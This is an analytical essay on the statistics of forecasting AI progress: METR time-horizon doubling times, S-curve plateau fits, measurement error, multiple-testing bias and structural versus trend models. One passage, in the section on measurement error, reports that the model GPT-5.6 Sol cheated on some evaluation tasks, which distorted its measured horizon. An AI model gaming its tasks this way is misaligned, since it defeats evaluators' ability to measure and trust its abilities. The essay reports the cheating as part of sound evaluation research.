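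Testing a model's intermediate quantities requires measuring them well, and algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure precisely. Ho and colleagues used the ECI to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. They measured how capability rises with compute within families of Llama models that share a training recipe, then attributed the rest of the frontier's progress to better algorithms. Their central estimate is a sixfold fall each year. The estimates based on the first two generations of Llama are fivefold and fourfold, and the one based on Llama 3.1 is twentyfold. The full range runs from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50, so a structural model could assume that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold or thirtyfold a year and pass this test either way.

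Some causal claims predict a change once an observable condition is met. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts that once horizons reach tens of hours, AI research will be substantially automated and the time to reach a one-month horizon will shorten. If the reports of week-long horizons in November 2026 are right, that condition has been met. A doubling time that stays the same or lengthens over the next two doublings would count against the prediction. A shorter doubling time would fit the prediction, but could also have other causes, such as a new training method.

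### What a winning forecast leaves open

Suppose a date-only line goes on to beat every structural model for several years. It would still be wrong to conclude that compute doesn't matter. In "To Explain or to Predict?" (2010), the statistician Galit Shmueli argued that the best model for prediction can differ from the true one even when the forecaster knows the true one's form. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

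noise + bias² + estimation variance.

Leaving out a real cause adds bias. Including it adds variance, because the forecaster has to estimate another coefficient from limited data. For a linear model and new cases that resemble the old ones, leaving out a variable improves predictions on average when

σ² > b²S.

σ² is the variance of the noise, b is the variable's true effect, and S is the part of its variation, summed over the data, that the other predictors don't explain.

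Frontier AI data come close to the conditions in which a model that omits a real cause forecasts better than one that includes it, because compute and release date are correlated. In an invented example, the log compute of 15 models has a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, and release date explains 98% of that variation. S is then about 0.68. If the noise has a standard deviation of half a doubling, σ² is 0.25, and compute is worth including only if a tenfold increase in it, at a fixed date, adds more than about 0.6 doublings to the horizon. If the true effect were half a doubling, compute would be a real cause, but forecasts would still be better without it.

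Qian and Qian (2026), in *When Does Forecasting Reveal Temporal Structure?*, asked when the winner of a forecasting contest is also the true mechanism. They studied simulated series in which an input affects an output after some delay, and a forecaster tries to find the delay by picking the one with the lowest error. Let Δ be the gap in ideal mean squared error between the true delay and its closest rival, and let τ be the largest difference between any candidate's measured error and its ideal error. The true delay is certain to win if

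Δ > 2τ.

In the worst case, chance raises the true candidate's measured error by τ and lowers its rival's by τ, so the gap between their actual errors must exceed 2τ to guarantee that the true candidate still measures better.

In tests with fitted models, Qian and Qian found that choosing the delay with the lowest forecast error gave the wrong delay 38% of the time. The condition held in fewer than 2% of cases, and none of the mistakes were among them. When the condition fails, the choice may still be right, but the forecast errors can't guarantee that it is.

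Their simulations do not model AI progress, and they always include the true mechanism among the candidates, which no AI forecaster can count on. The inequality is still a useful check. In the 2024 comparison by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, the chosen equation for algorithmic progress had about 0.3% lower error than a close rival in which algorithms improve only the use of data. Even if that were the true gap, the ranking could guarantee which equation describes the mechanism only if both errors were accurate to within about 0.15%.

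A tiny gap in forecast error doesn't make the mechanism unknowable, however. In the simplest version of their problem, with two equally likely delays, an ideal judge who looks at the whole series picks the wrong one with probability

Φ(−√(nΔ)/(2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and n is the number of observations. If the gap is 5% of the noise variance, forecasters would hardly notice it. With 500 observations the judge is wrong less than 1% of the time. With 15, the judge is wrong a third of the time.

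## What a few dozen data points can decide

The calculation with 15 observations assumed that they were independent. METR's data contain about that many frontier models, but they provide less information than 15 independent measurements would. In the list that Ge and colleagues took from METR, OpenAI made 11 of the 15 models, Anthropic three and xAI one. Three of the models are versions of GPT-4 and two are versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Successive versions share staff, methods and training data, so if one is above the trend, the next probably will be too.

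Statisticians describe this loss with an effective sample size. If each error has a correlation ρ with the one before, and the correlation fades steadily after that, n observations tell a forecaster roughly as much about a trend as

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 15 models are worth five. The formula is meant for long series, and estimating ρ well would itself take more models than there are.

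Repeated attempts at the same task also add less information than they seem to. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, a model would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure is 83%. If the correlation between attempts were 0.5, six attempts would provide less information than two independent ones.

An error shared across models distorts a trend only if it affects new models differently from old ones. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by 30%, every horizon would be 30% too long, but the doubling time would be unchanged. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) explains that models' results are correlated, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* complains that the intervals of GPT-4 and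 Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap although the newer model is obviously better. Both models attempted many of the same tasks, so the overlap doesn't prove that the test failed to separate them.

The short time span of the data also limits the evidence. METR's series begins with GPT-2 in February 2019, so it is long enough to test only one five-year forecast without overlap. Epoch's comparison of eight curves mostly tested forecasts six months ahead, and its time-horizon tests covered about 27 months, enough for four separate six-month windows.

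Changes in the trend are rarer still, and most analysts see only one, in 2024. If such breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, one break in seven years gives a 95% interval for their frequency from one every 280 years to one every 15 months. A forecaster can learn very little from that range about whether the present trend will last until 2030.

### Three doubling times in one table

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a different doubling time for each starting date. The last two columns below project each rate forward from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, counting a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000.

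| Models included | Doubling time | One-month horizon | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |

The choice of starting date shifts the forecast date for a one-month horizon by 17 months and for a one-year horizon by two and a half years. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes both estimates from other starting dates. The interval accounts for uncertainty about which tasks were sampled, but not for the choice of starting date.

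A longer window gives a more precise slope. If models appear at a steady rate, the standard error of the slope is about

σ√12/(W√n),

where σ is the scatter around the line, W is the length of the window and n is the number of models in it. Halving the window also halves the number of models, so the error becomes 2.8 times as large. But a longer window may include a period when progress followed a different trend. In 2007 the economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed that forecasters can do better by keeping some data from before a break, because the gain in precision can outweigh the bias. How much to keep depends on the date and size of the break, which are hard to estimate from 11 frontier models.

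People therefore choose the window partly on theoretical grounds. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* accepts the faster recent rate but predicts a slower one in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November 2026 update reportedly gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is slower than the 89-day rate and much faster than the long-run rate, but METR also changed the tasks, so the update is weak evidence on whether progress has slowed.

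Changing the tasks alone can change the trend. With the starting date held at 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on METR's original tasks and 131 days on the suite it introduced in January. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two trends measure slightly different things.

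### A plateau forecast from 15 models

The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data has three constants:

h = γ × sigmoid(δ₁d + δ₂).

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, which is 6 June 2025 in this fit. Frontier horizons were then about 100 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes.

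The fit minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. If a curve missed all 15 horizons by 20%, the four longest (o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) would contribute about 90% of the total squared error. On METR's logarithmic scale, each miss would count equally, and those four would contribute 27%. An S-curve has a nearly straight middle section that can follow the last few points closely, and large proportional errors on GPT-2 or GPT-3 add almost nothing to the total error. METR's line has to fit both GPT-2's horizon of two seconds and GPT-5's horizon of two hours.

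The last few data points cannot show whether growth is linear or exponential. METR's original time-horizon estimates rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A straight line and an exponential curve drawn between those two points both pass within METR's 95% intervals for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5.

Ge and colleagues also had a theory of why progress would level off. They treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying model can do:

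h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d)).

b is the capability of base models and r is the quality of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. When both follow S-curves, the estimated turning points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves first looks exponential and later levels off. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each technology adds a roughly constant amount to the growth rate until it saturates. With four technologies that each add one unit, the growth rate falls from four units to three, then two, one and zero as they mature. Exponential growth can continue only if new technologies keep arriving, and they leave it to experts in the field to judge whether another advance as large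 as reasoning is coming.

This is a reasonable account of how technologies develop, but 15 models are hardly enough to test it. The trend has six constants, compared with two in METR's line. The last frontier model on the list that clearly lacked reasoning training came out in October 2024, a month before the estimated turning point for base models. After that, we can observe only the product of the two parts.

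The errors they report also depend heavily on the fitting method:

| Trend | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base × reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The version with two exponentials can get arbitrarily close to METR's curve if its reasoning effect is set near zero, so its shape can't explain why its error is more than eight times as large. Ge and colleagues fitted the base-times-reasoning models to successes and failures on individual tasks and the single S-curve to horizons, and they took METR's line from a fit to log horizons. They then scored every model on horizons.

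They acknowledge that all the scores are in-sample and that their models have more constants. They present the work as a demonstration that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a rigorous forecast. Moss (2026) independently supports that modest claim in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which fits four growth curves to METR's newer data, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. All four had a Brier score of 0.067, and their cross-validated scores were also close. Three of them eventually reach a one-month horizon, while the fourth levels off and almost never reaches it.

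METR's estimates for the next models were above the 200-minute ceiling implied by the single S-curve. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the Ge data, and METR had published an estimate for it by December 2025, before the paper appeared. Its horizon on the original tasks was 289 minutes, with an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the true value could be below the ceiling. On 20 February 2026, 16 days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, later corrected to 12. That estimate used newer tasks, which had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, but an increase of that size explains only a small part of the gap between 12 hours and the ceiling.

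Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among premature predictions that growth would level off into an S-curve, ahead of repeated forecasts about solar power. The post accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but criticizes forecasters for tending to place the end at the time they are writing.

The base-times-reasoning forecast took longer to test because it didn't predict a plateau until the summer of 2026. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of about ten hours in November 2026. The horizon reported that month was about a work week, nearly four times as long. If that second-hand figure is right, METR's long-run exponential was too low, and a curve that follows it until July and then flattens was even further off.

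### Measurement error at the top of the range

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

The reason is a shortage of hard tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained frontier models' time horizons for much of 2025. The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 30 hours. METR timed people completing only five of those 31 and estimated the lengths of the rest. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success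 rate drops to 50%.

The shape of METR's success curve then determines much of the answer. Until March 2026 the fit included a penalty on steep slopes, which METR removed as a mistake. For strong models, the penalty made the curve fall too slowly and cross 50% too late. Removing it cut recent horizons by up to 20%, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. The same analysis tried other reasonable choices, with these results for Claude Opus 4.6:

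| Method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Leaving out the public tasks matters mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few machine-learning research problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the research problems.

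METR also tried counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change could only improve its record. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Noise in task lengths is more worrying for the trend. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to rank there partly because someone overestimated their length. This inflates the horizons of models that can do the longest tasks and hardly affects the others. In METR's analysis, correcting for it made no substantial difference to 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5, but could cut Opus 4.6's by 25 to 40%. METR considers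 the size of the correction very uncertain. If it is right, some of the recent acceleration comes from errors in the task lengths.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the human timings. There were about three successful timings per task, METR recruited the participants mainly through its employees' professional networks, and hourly pay gave them a reason to work slowly. METR also paid bonuses for speed, though. If all the timings are too long by the same factor, the doubling time is still right. METR adds that its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would have little effect on the long-run trend. But METR's note also credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague, with pointing out that a systematic error in the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of those tasks have no human timings.

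GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem, because it cheated on some tasks. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways in June:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not call any of these a robust measurement. The lowest and highest differ by more than four and a half doublings, which would take over a year at a doubling time of 89 days and about two and a half years at 196 days.

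One bad measurement distorts a long trend less than these ranges might suggest. If 11 models are spread evenly over two years and follow the 89-day doubling time, doubling the last model's measured horizon shortens the fitted doubling time only to about 84 days. With six models over one year, it shortens to about 76 days. Measurement error therefore weakens claims about the past few months more than it weakens the claim that horizons have grown exponentially since 2019.

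New tasks would help, and METR's November update reportedly includes longer ones. But Lee calculates that a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, even if METR could find skilled programmers with a month to spare. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty for AI systems may not keep rising with task length as it has up to 30 hours. If it rises more slowly among the new tasks, measured horizons will rise sharply without an equal gain in ability. Forecasters who join old and new measurements into one series could mistake that increase for a change in AI progress.

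### The cost of trying many curves

A forecaster who tries several curves and reports the best will overstate its accuracy, even if every calculation is correct. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado worked out the size of this effect for investment strategies, which people can test on past prices thousands of times at almost no cost. Suppose N strategies have no skill, and their measured scores vary independently around zero with standard deviation s. The best score will on average be about

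s × [(1 − c) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + c Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, e is about 2.718 and c is about 0.577. The best of ten comes out about 1.6 standard deviations above zero, and the best of 100 about 2.5.

In a 2014 paper with Jonathan Borwein and Qiji Jim Zhu, Bailey and López de Prado applied this to the Sharpe ratio, an investment's average excess return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. An annual ratio of 1 is respectable. With five years of data, someone who tries 45 independent strategies can expect to find one with a ratio of 1 even if none has any merit. Bailey and López de Prado's "deflated Sharpe ratio" therefore compares the best strategy's ratio with the highest that luck alone would produce, rather than with zero. It also adjusts for the length of the record and for unusually frequent extreme returns.

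The same arithmetic applies to forecasting AI. Suppose ten curves are equally good, and the measured RMSE of each has an independent standard error of 20%. The lowest measured RMSE will be, on average, about 30% below that curve's true RMSE. Curves fitted to the same AI models make similar errors, so ten of them act like fewer independent trials, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

The number of analyses tried before a forecast is published is hard to count. Four curve shapes, three starting dates, two error scales and three ways of treating cheating make 72 possible analyses of METR's data. A forecaster may run only a few of them but choose those few after seeing the chart. Selection also happens across people. If 50 bloggers each fit one curve, the most striking result gets the most readers, even though each blogger tried only one.

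Bailey, López de Prado and their co-authors also proposed a direct test for overfitting. They cut the record into blocks, pick the strategy that does best on half of the blocks, and check whether it falls below the median on the other half. They repeat this for every way of choosing the halves. Sixteen blocks allow 12,870 splits. Eleven frontier models might make four blocks of two or three models each, which allow only six splits, so the method, which detects overfitting in long records, is of little use for a record this short.

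*The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book by a builder of trading systems, tries to apply these ideas to AI. It proposes a "Deflated Capability Forecast" that widens a forecast's interval to allow for the search behind it. Saks predicted in advance that the method would widen one well-known forecast's interval by a factor of at least 2.3, but the factor was 1.285. He reports the failure and blames his expectation, not the method. The adaptation is still unproven because, as Saks concedes, the financial formula assumes independent returns from an unchanging process and requires knowing the number of trials, which published forecasts rarely disclose.

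Forecasters can reduce the problem more simply by naming their curve, starting date and error measure before they look at the results, as Epoch did with its six-month window. They can also publish every version they tried.

### Borrowing evidence from other technologies

Fifteen models cannot provide several independent five-year forecasts, however carefully researchers analyze them. Other technologies have longer histories, and pooling those histories gives many more tests.

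Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik did this in 2013 with data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy technologies and computer hardware. They compared six equations by fitting each to data up to a past date and predicting later costs, then repeating this for other dates. Two of the equations correspond closely to the dispute about AI. Moore's law, in its general form, has cost y fall exponentially with time, and Wright's law has it fall as a power of cumulative production x:

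log y = a − μt and log y = a′ − w log x.

Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law came close because production also tended to grow exponentially. If production grows at rate g, Wright's law implies that cost falls exponentially with time at the rate μ = wg, as Devendra Sahal had pointed out decades earlier. Even data from 62 technologies could do little to separate the two explanations while production and time moved together. AI forecasters face the same difficulty with date and compute.

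Farmer and François Lafond turned in 2016 to the size of forecast errors. They used 53 technologies and modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift. Each year brings the usual change plus a surprise, and the surprise is permanent. If surprises are independent with standard deviation K, and the forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

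K²(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future surprises. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated drift, which pushes the forecast further off every year. The table gives the typical error in doublings, assuming K is one doubling.

| Years of past changes | One year ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

With only two years of data instead of 20, the one-year forecast is nearly as good, but the five-year forecast is much worse. A curve's success over six months is therefore poor evidence that it will be accurate in 2030.

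METR's straight line rests on a more optimistic assumption, that a surprise affects only one model and the next is expected to return to the line. In a random walk, the next model starts from wherever the last one ended. AI progress could follow either pattern, or something between them, and the two give very different intervals for distant dates.

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by fitting it to five yearly changes at a time and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. To pool the errors across technologies, they divided each technology's errors by its volatility. The pooled errors followed the predicted distribution well once they let part of each year's surprise carry over into the next. With their preferred amount of carry-over, a five-year forecast from five years of data has errors nearly 30% larger than the simple formula gives.

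Pooling gives a realistic interval width only if AI resembles the technologies in the pool. The pooled data describe costs, which may behave differently from time horizons or benchmark scores, and the 53 technologies all improved significantly. None of them helped to design its own successor the way coding agents now do. A forecaster who believes that AI research is about to speed itself up has a coherent reason to reject the comparison, and the pooled data can't refute that belief. Borrowing only a growth rate from the pool would also work badly, because AI time horizons have been doubling several times a year. It makes more sense to borrow the way errors grow as forecasts look further ahead, and to estimate the drift and volatility from AI data, however roughly.

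### Priors and averages

A prior is what a forecaster believes before seeing the data, expressed as a probability distribution. When data are scarce, the prior carries much of the weight. Suppose theory suggests two doublings of the horizon a year, with a standard error of 1, and recent models suggest 4.1, with a standard error of 0.5. If both errors follow normal distributions, the combined estimate weights each figure by one over its squared error:

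(4 × 4.1 + 1 × 2)/(4 + 1) = 3.7 doublings a year.

That is a doubling every 99 days. But the standard error of 0.5 covers only uncertainty about the past trend. If the forecaster also thinks the trend could change, with a standard deviation of one doubling a year, the weight on the data falls from 4 to 0.8. The estimate then drops to 2.9 doublings a year, or one every 125 days, even though the data are the same.

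Moss shows how far such choices can move a date, using the example of an 80% horizon of 125 working years, which someone might consider enough for an AI to automate coding. A person who believes only in accelerating curves gets a date between mid-2030 and spring 2031, depending on how they define the 80% horizon. A straight line on the log scale makes the date about 1.7 years later, and a curve that levels off almost never reaches that horizon. The data give hardly any reason to prefer one of these curves, so the choice depends mostly on the person's prior.

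Astral Codex Ten offers a default for people who distrust every theory of AI progress. Lindy's law, in the version the post uses, gives a trend that has lasted t years a probability of

t/(t + s)

of lasting another s. If the AI trend began in 2019 and is seven years old, it has a 22% chance of ending within two years. This looks like a way around arguments about causes, but someone has to decide when the trend began. For a trend that started in 2024 and is two years old, the chance of its ending within two years is 50%. The post itself prefers an understanding of the underlying process where one is available, as with an epidemic whose rate of spread is known.

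Theory can provide better priors when it concerns something measurable. Limits on electricity, chip production or company budgets can rule out some paths for compute growth, but the forecaster must still estimate how less compute would affect capability. The AI Futures Model's assumption that each doubling of the horizon gets easier is also a prior, but it has much less support.

Averaging several forecasts avoids having to pick one. If N forecasts have the same error variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

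σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

Averaging ten forecasts reduces the typical error by 68% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 9% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Forecasts of AI capability are probably closer to the second case, because many of them start from METR's time-horizon estimates and will share any error in them.

The average also depends on whether people average doubling times or growth rates. The mean of the two doubling times, 196.5 and 88.6 days, is about 143 days. Averaging the corresponding growth rates, 1.9 and 4.1 doublings a year, gives a doubling time of 122 days. Neither method is wrong, but they lead to different forecast dates.

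Averaging works badly when forecasts disagree about what kind of future is coming. If one curve levels off at 200 minutes and another reaches 3,200, their midpoint on a log scale is 800 minutes, which neither forecaster expects. Giving each possibility a probability is better, because the forecaster can then plan for both a plateau and rapid growth, and adjust the probabilities as new models arrive.

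Evidence from other fields favours combining forecasts. In the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 time series from business, economics and other areas, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger showed how to choose weights that minimise the error of a combined forecast, but later researchers have often found that equal weights do as well or better, because estimating the weights adds error. With so few independent tests of forecasts of AI capabilities, there is little basis for anything but equal weights or weights chosen by judgment.

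## Which approach holds up when the inputs change

Averaging a date-based forecast with a compute-based one makes little difference until compute growth changes and the two forecasts diverge.

Suppose the ECI has risen by 14 points a year while training compute has grown fivefold a year. A fivefold increase is 0.70 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so all three equations below fit the past equally well.

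| Equation for the ECI | Points a year if compute grows fivefold | Points a year if compute grows twofold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points per year | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points per tenfold increase in compute | 14 | 6 |
| 7 points per year and 10 per tenfold increase | 14 | 10 |

After three years of twofold growth, the forecast gains range from 18 to 42 points, a gap equal to more than a year and a half of progress at the old rate. The forecast for this slower period depends entirely on b, the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds at a fixed date, and equals 14 − 0.4b points a year.

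Real compute doesn't follow its trend exactly, which gives forecasters a little information about b. In the earlier invented example of 15 models, release date explained 98% of the variation in log compute. If ECI scores scatter around the true equation by about 3 points, the standard error of b is 3.6. A forecaster who estimates b at 10 then has a 95% interval from about 2 to 18, and the forecast for the slower period ranges from 7 to 13 points a year. This problem, called collinearity, affects every input that has grown along with compute. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) notes that the release dates on METR's chart combine several of these inputs.

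Small models released late and large models released early would help separate the effect of compute from the effect of release date, but forecasters who keep only frontier models discard most of them. Adding them back creates another problem, because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. The small model's score then depends partly on the larger model's compute, which isn't counted in the small model's training total.

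### Lucas's critique and Sims's reply

Economists had this argument fifty years ago. In "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique" (1976), Robert Lucas described the forecasting models of his day with an equation like

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, ε is a random shock and θ stands for the fitted coefficients. To evaluate a policy, economists changed x and kept θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ reflects the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy therefore changes θ as well.

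Inflation and unemployment were the famous case. Suppose

unemployment = normal rate − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

If people expect 2% inflation, unemployment will be one percentage point below normal in years with 4% inflation. An economist with these data might recommend permanent 4% inflation, but unemployment would return to normal once people came to expect 4%.

A cap on training compute would raise the same problem for structural models of AI. A model whose exponents stay fixed may be wrong about how developers respond. They might move researchers to efficiency work or spend more on inference, which would change the relation between compute and capability. Models such as GATE, which treat investment as a decision, cover part of this response.

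Christopher Sims replied on behalf of the data in "Macroeconomics and Reality" (1980). To separate causes from each other, builders of structural models had assumed that many variables had no direct effect on others, and Sims called these restrictions "incredible". He proposed vector autoregressions (VARs), which predict every variable from past values of all of them:

y(t) = c + A₁y(t−1) + … + Aₚy(t−p) + u(t).

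Now y is a list of variables, the A's are tables of coefficients, and u is the forecast error. Sims used six variables and four past quarters, which requires 150 coefficients. Even a small AI version with three variables (capability, compute and staff) and one past period would need 12.

In a 1982 paper, Sims added that real changes of policy regime are rare. Most policy moves resemble earlier ones, so people's expectations and the fitted coefficients hardly change. By that standard, a year in which compute grows fourfold instead of fivefold is ordinary, and a statistical model may still forecast accurately enough. An international cap on compute would be a new regime, so Lucas's objection would apply in full.

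### What happened when economists held contests

Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff ran the best-known comparison in 1983. They tested three structural models of exchange rates against a random walk, which predicts that tomorrow's rate will equal today's. The structural models explained exchange rates by money supplies, national incomes, interest rates and similar causes. Meese and Rogoff fitted them to data starting in March 1973, refitted them every month, and forecast rates from late 1976 to mid-1981. The table gives typical errors (RMSE) for 12-month-ahead forecasts, in approximate percentages.

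| Dollar against | Random walk | Three structural models | VAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| German mark | 13 | 16 to 19 | 15 |
| Japanese yen | 18 | 19 to 20 | 23 |
| British pound | 10 | 14 to 15 | 21 |

The structural models lost even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual later values of incomes, interest rates and the other inputs, so bad forecasts of the inputs can't explain the result. An AI forecaster who knew exactly how much compute every developer would use in 2028 could fail the same way if the equation relating compute to capability were wrong. The VAR also lost, so the result doesn't favor statistical models with many coefficients either.

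Exchange rates are unusually hard to forecast because traders who expect a currency to rise buy it immediately, which removes the predictable part of the movement. No similar mechanism makes AI capability growth harder to predict.

Structural models of whole economies have done better. In 2007 Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published a model of the US economy that derives its equations from the decisions of households and firms. They compared its forecasts for 1990 to 2004 with those of a VAR. The structural model's typical error in forecasting output was about 6% lower one quarter ahead and about a third lower three years ahead.

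But the choice of comparison model mattered. In 2013 Refet Gürkaynak, Burçin Kısacıkoğlu and Barbara Rossi tested the same model on the data available at the time of each forecast, and added simpler models to the comparison. For output growth, equations that used only the variable's own past values were typically best at short horizons, and the structural model was best at long ones. For inflation, the reverse was true.

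These results give AI forecasters some reason to trust theory more at longer horizons, but they don't establish a rule. The contests also barely tested Lucas's main concern, because they mostly covered economies whose institutions changed little.

A data-driven forecaster can also respond to a change after it happens. Suppose ECI growth falls from 14 to 10 points a year, and the forecaster always fits a line to the last two years of data. The estimated rate will be 13.4 after six months, 12 after a year and 10 after two. A structural forecaster with the right value of b would forecast 10 immediately. One who believed the compute-only equation would forecast 6, which is as far from the true rate as the old trend of 14.

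### If compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reaches something close to the compute-only equation by deriving it from assumptions about research. The derivation starts with a time horizon h that depends on effective compute, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A. Writing g for growth rates,

g_h = k(g_C + g_A),

where k is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more effective compute.

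The next step needs an equation for algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use the research equation that most models with feedback share, with computing power for experiments, E, as the only research input. If E grows steadily, efficiency settles into growth of

g_A = (λ/β)g_E.

Because compute has grown so fast, they calculate that efficiency gets halfway to this steady rate within months. They then assume that developers split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, so that both grow at the same rate g. Substituting gives

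g_h = k(1 + λ/β)g.

Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so k must also have been constant over that range. If k stays constant, halving compute growth halves horizon growth.

The paper estimates k at about 0.45 and borrows a value of 0.95 for λ/β. Under the model, if compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, which is close to METR's long-run trend. If compute grows only twofold a year, the doubling time rises to nearly 14 months.

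The contestable step is leaving research labour out of the second equation. The researchers acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. If labour never limits progress, adding AI researchers doesn't speed it up. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that the question is whether labour and compute are complements in AI research, so that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

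An appendix adds human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year, to the formula. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45%, only slightly less than the original 50%. But this calculation doesn't count AI agents as labour. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold while growth in research labour, including agents, rose from 1.6-fold to fourfold, horizon growth would fall by only about 15% by the same formula.

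The experimental evidence comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in compute but were trained in nearly the same way, which avoids the collinearity problem. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They measured the Llama horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in nearly straight lines with similar slopes. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its compute.

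The researchers don't consider this evidence decisive, since it covers only two model families and the lines flatten somewhat at the top. It also tests only half of the argument, because comparing models that share an algorithm can't measure the effect of experiments that improve algorithms. With λ/β at 0.95, those experiments account for nearly half of the predicted growth in horizons.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. In this scenario, compute growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

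The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon starts shorter, so more of the required growth falls in the slow period. If compute growth halves in 2028, a milestone that was one year away at that point takes two years, and one that was seven years away takes fourteen.

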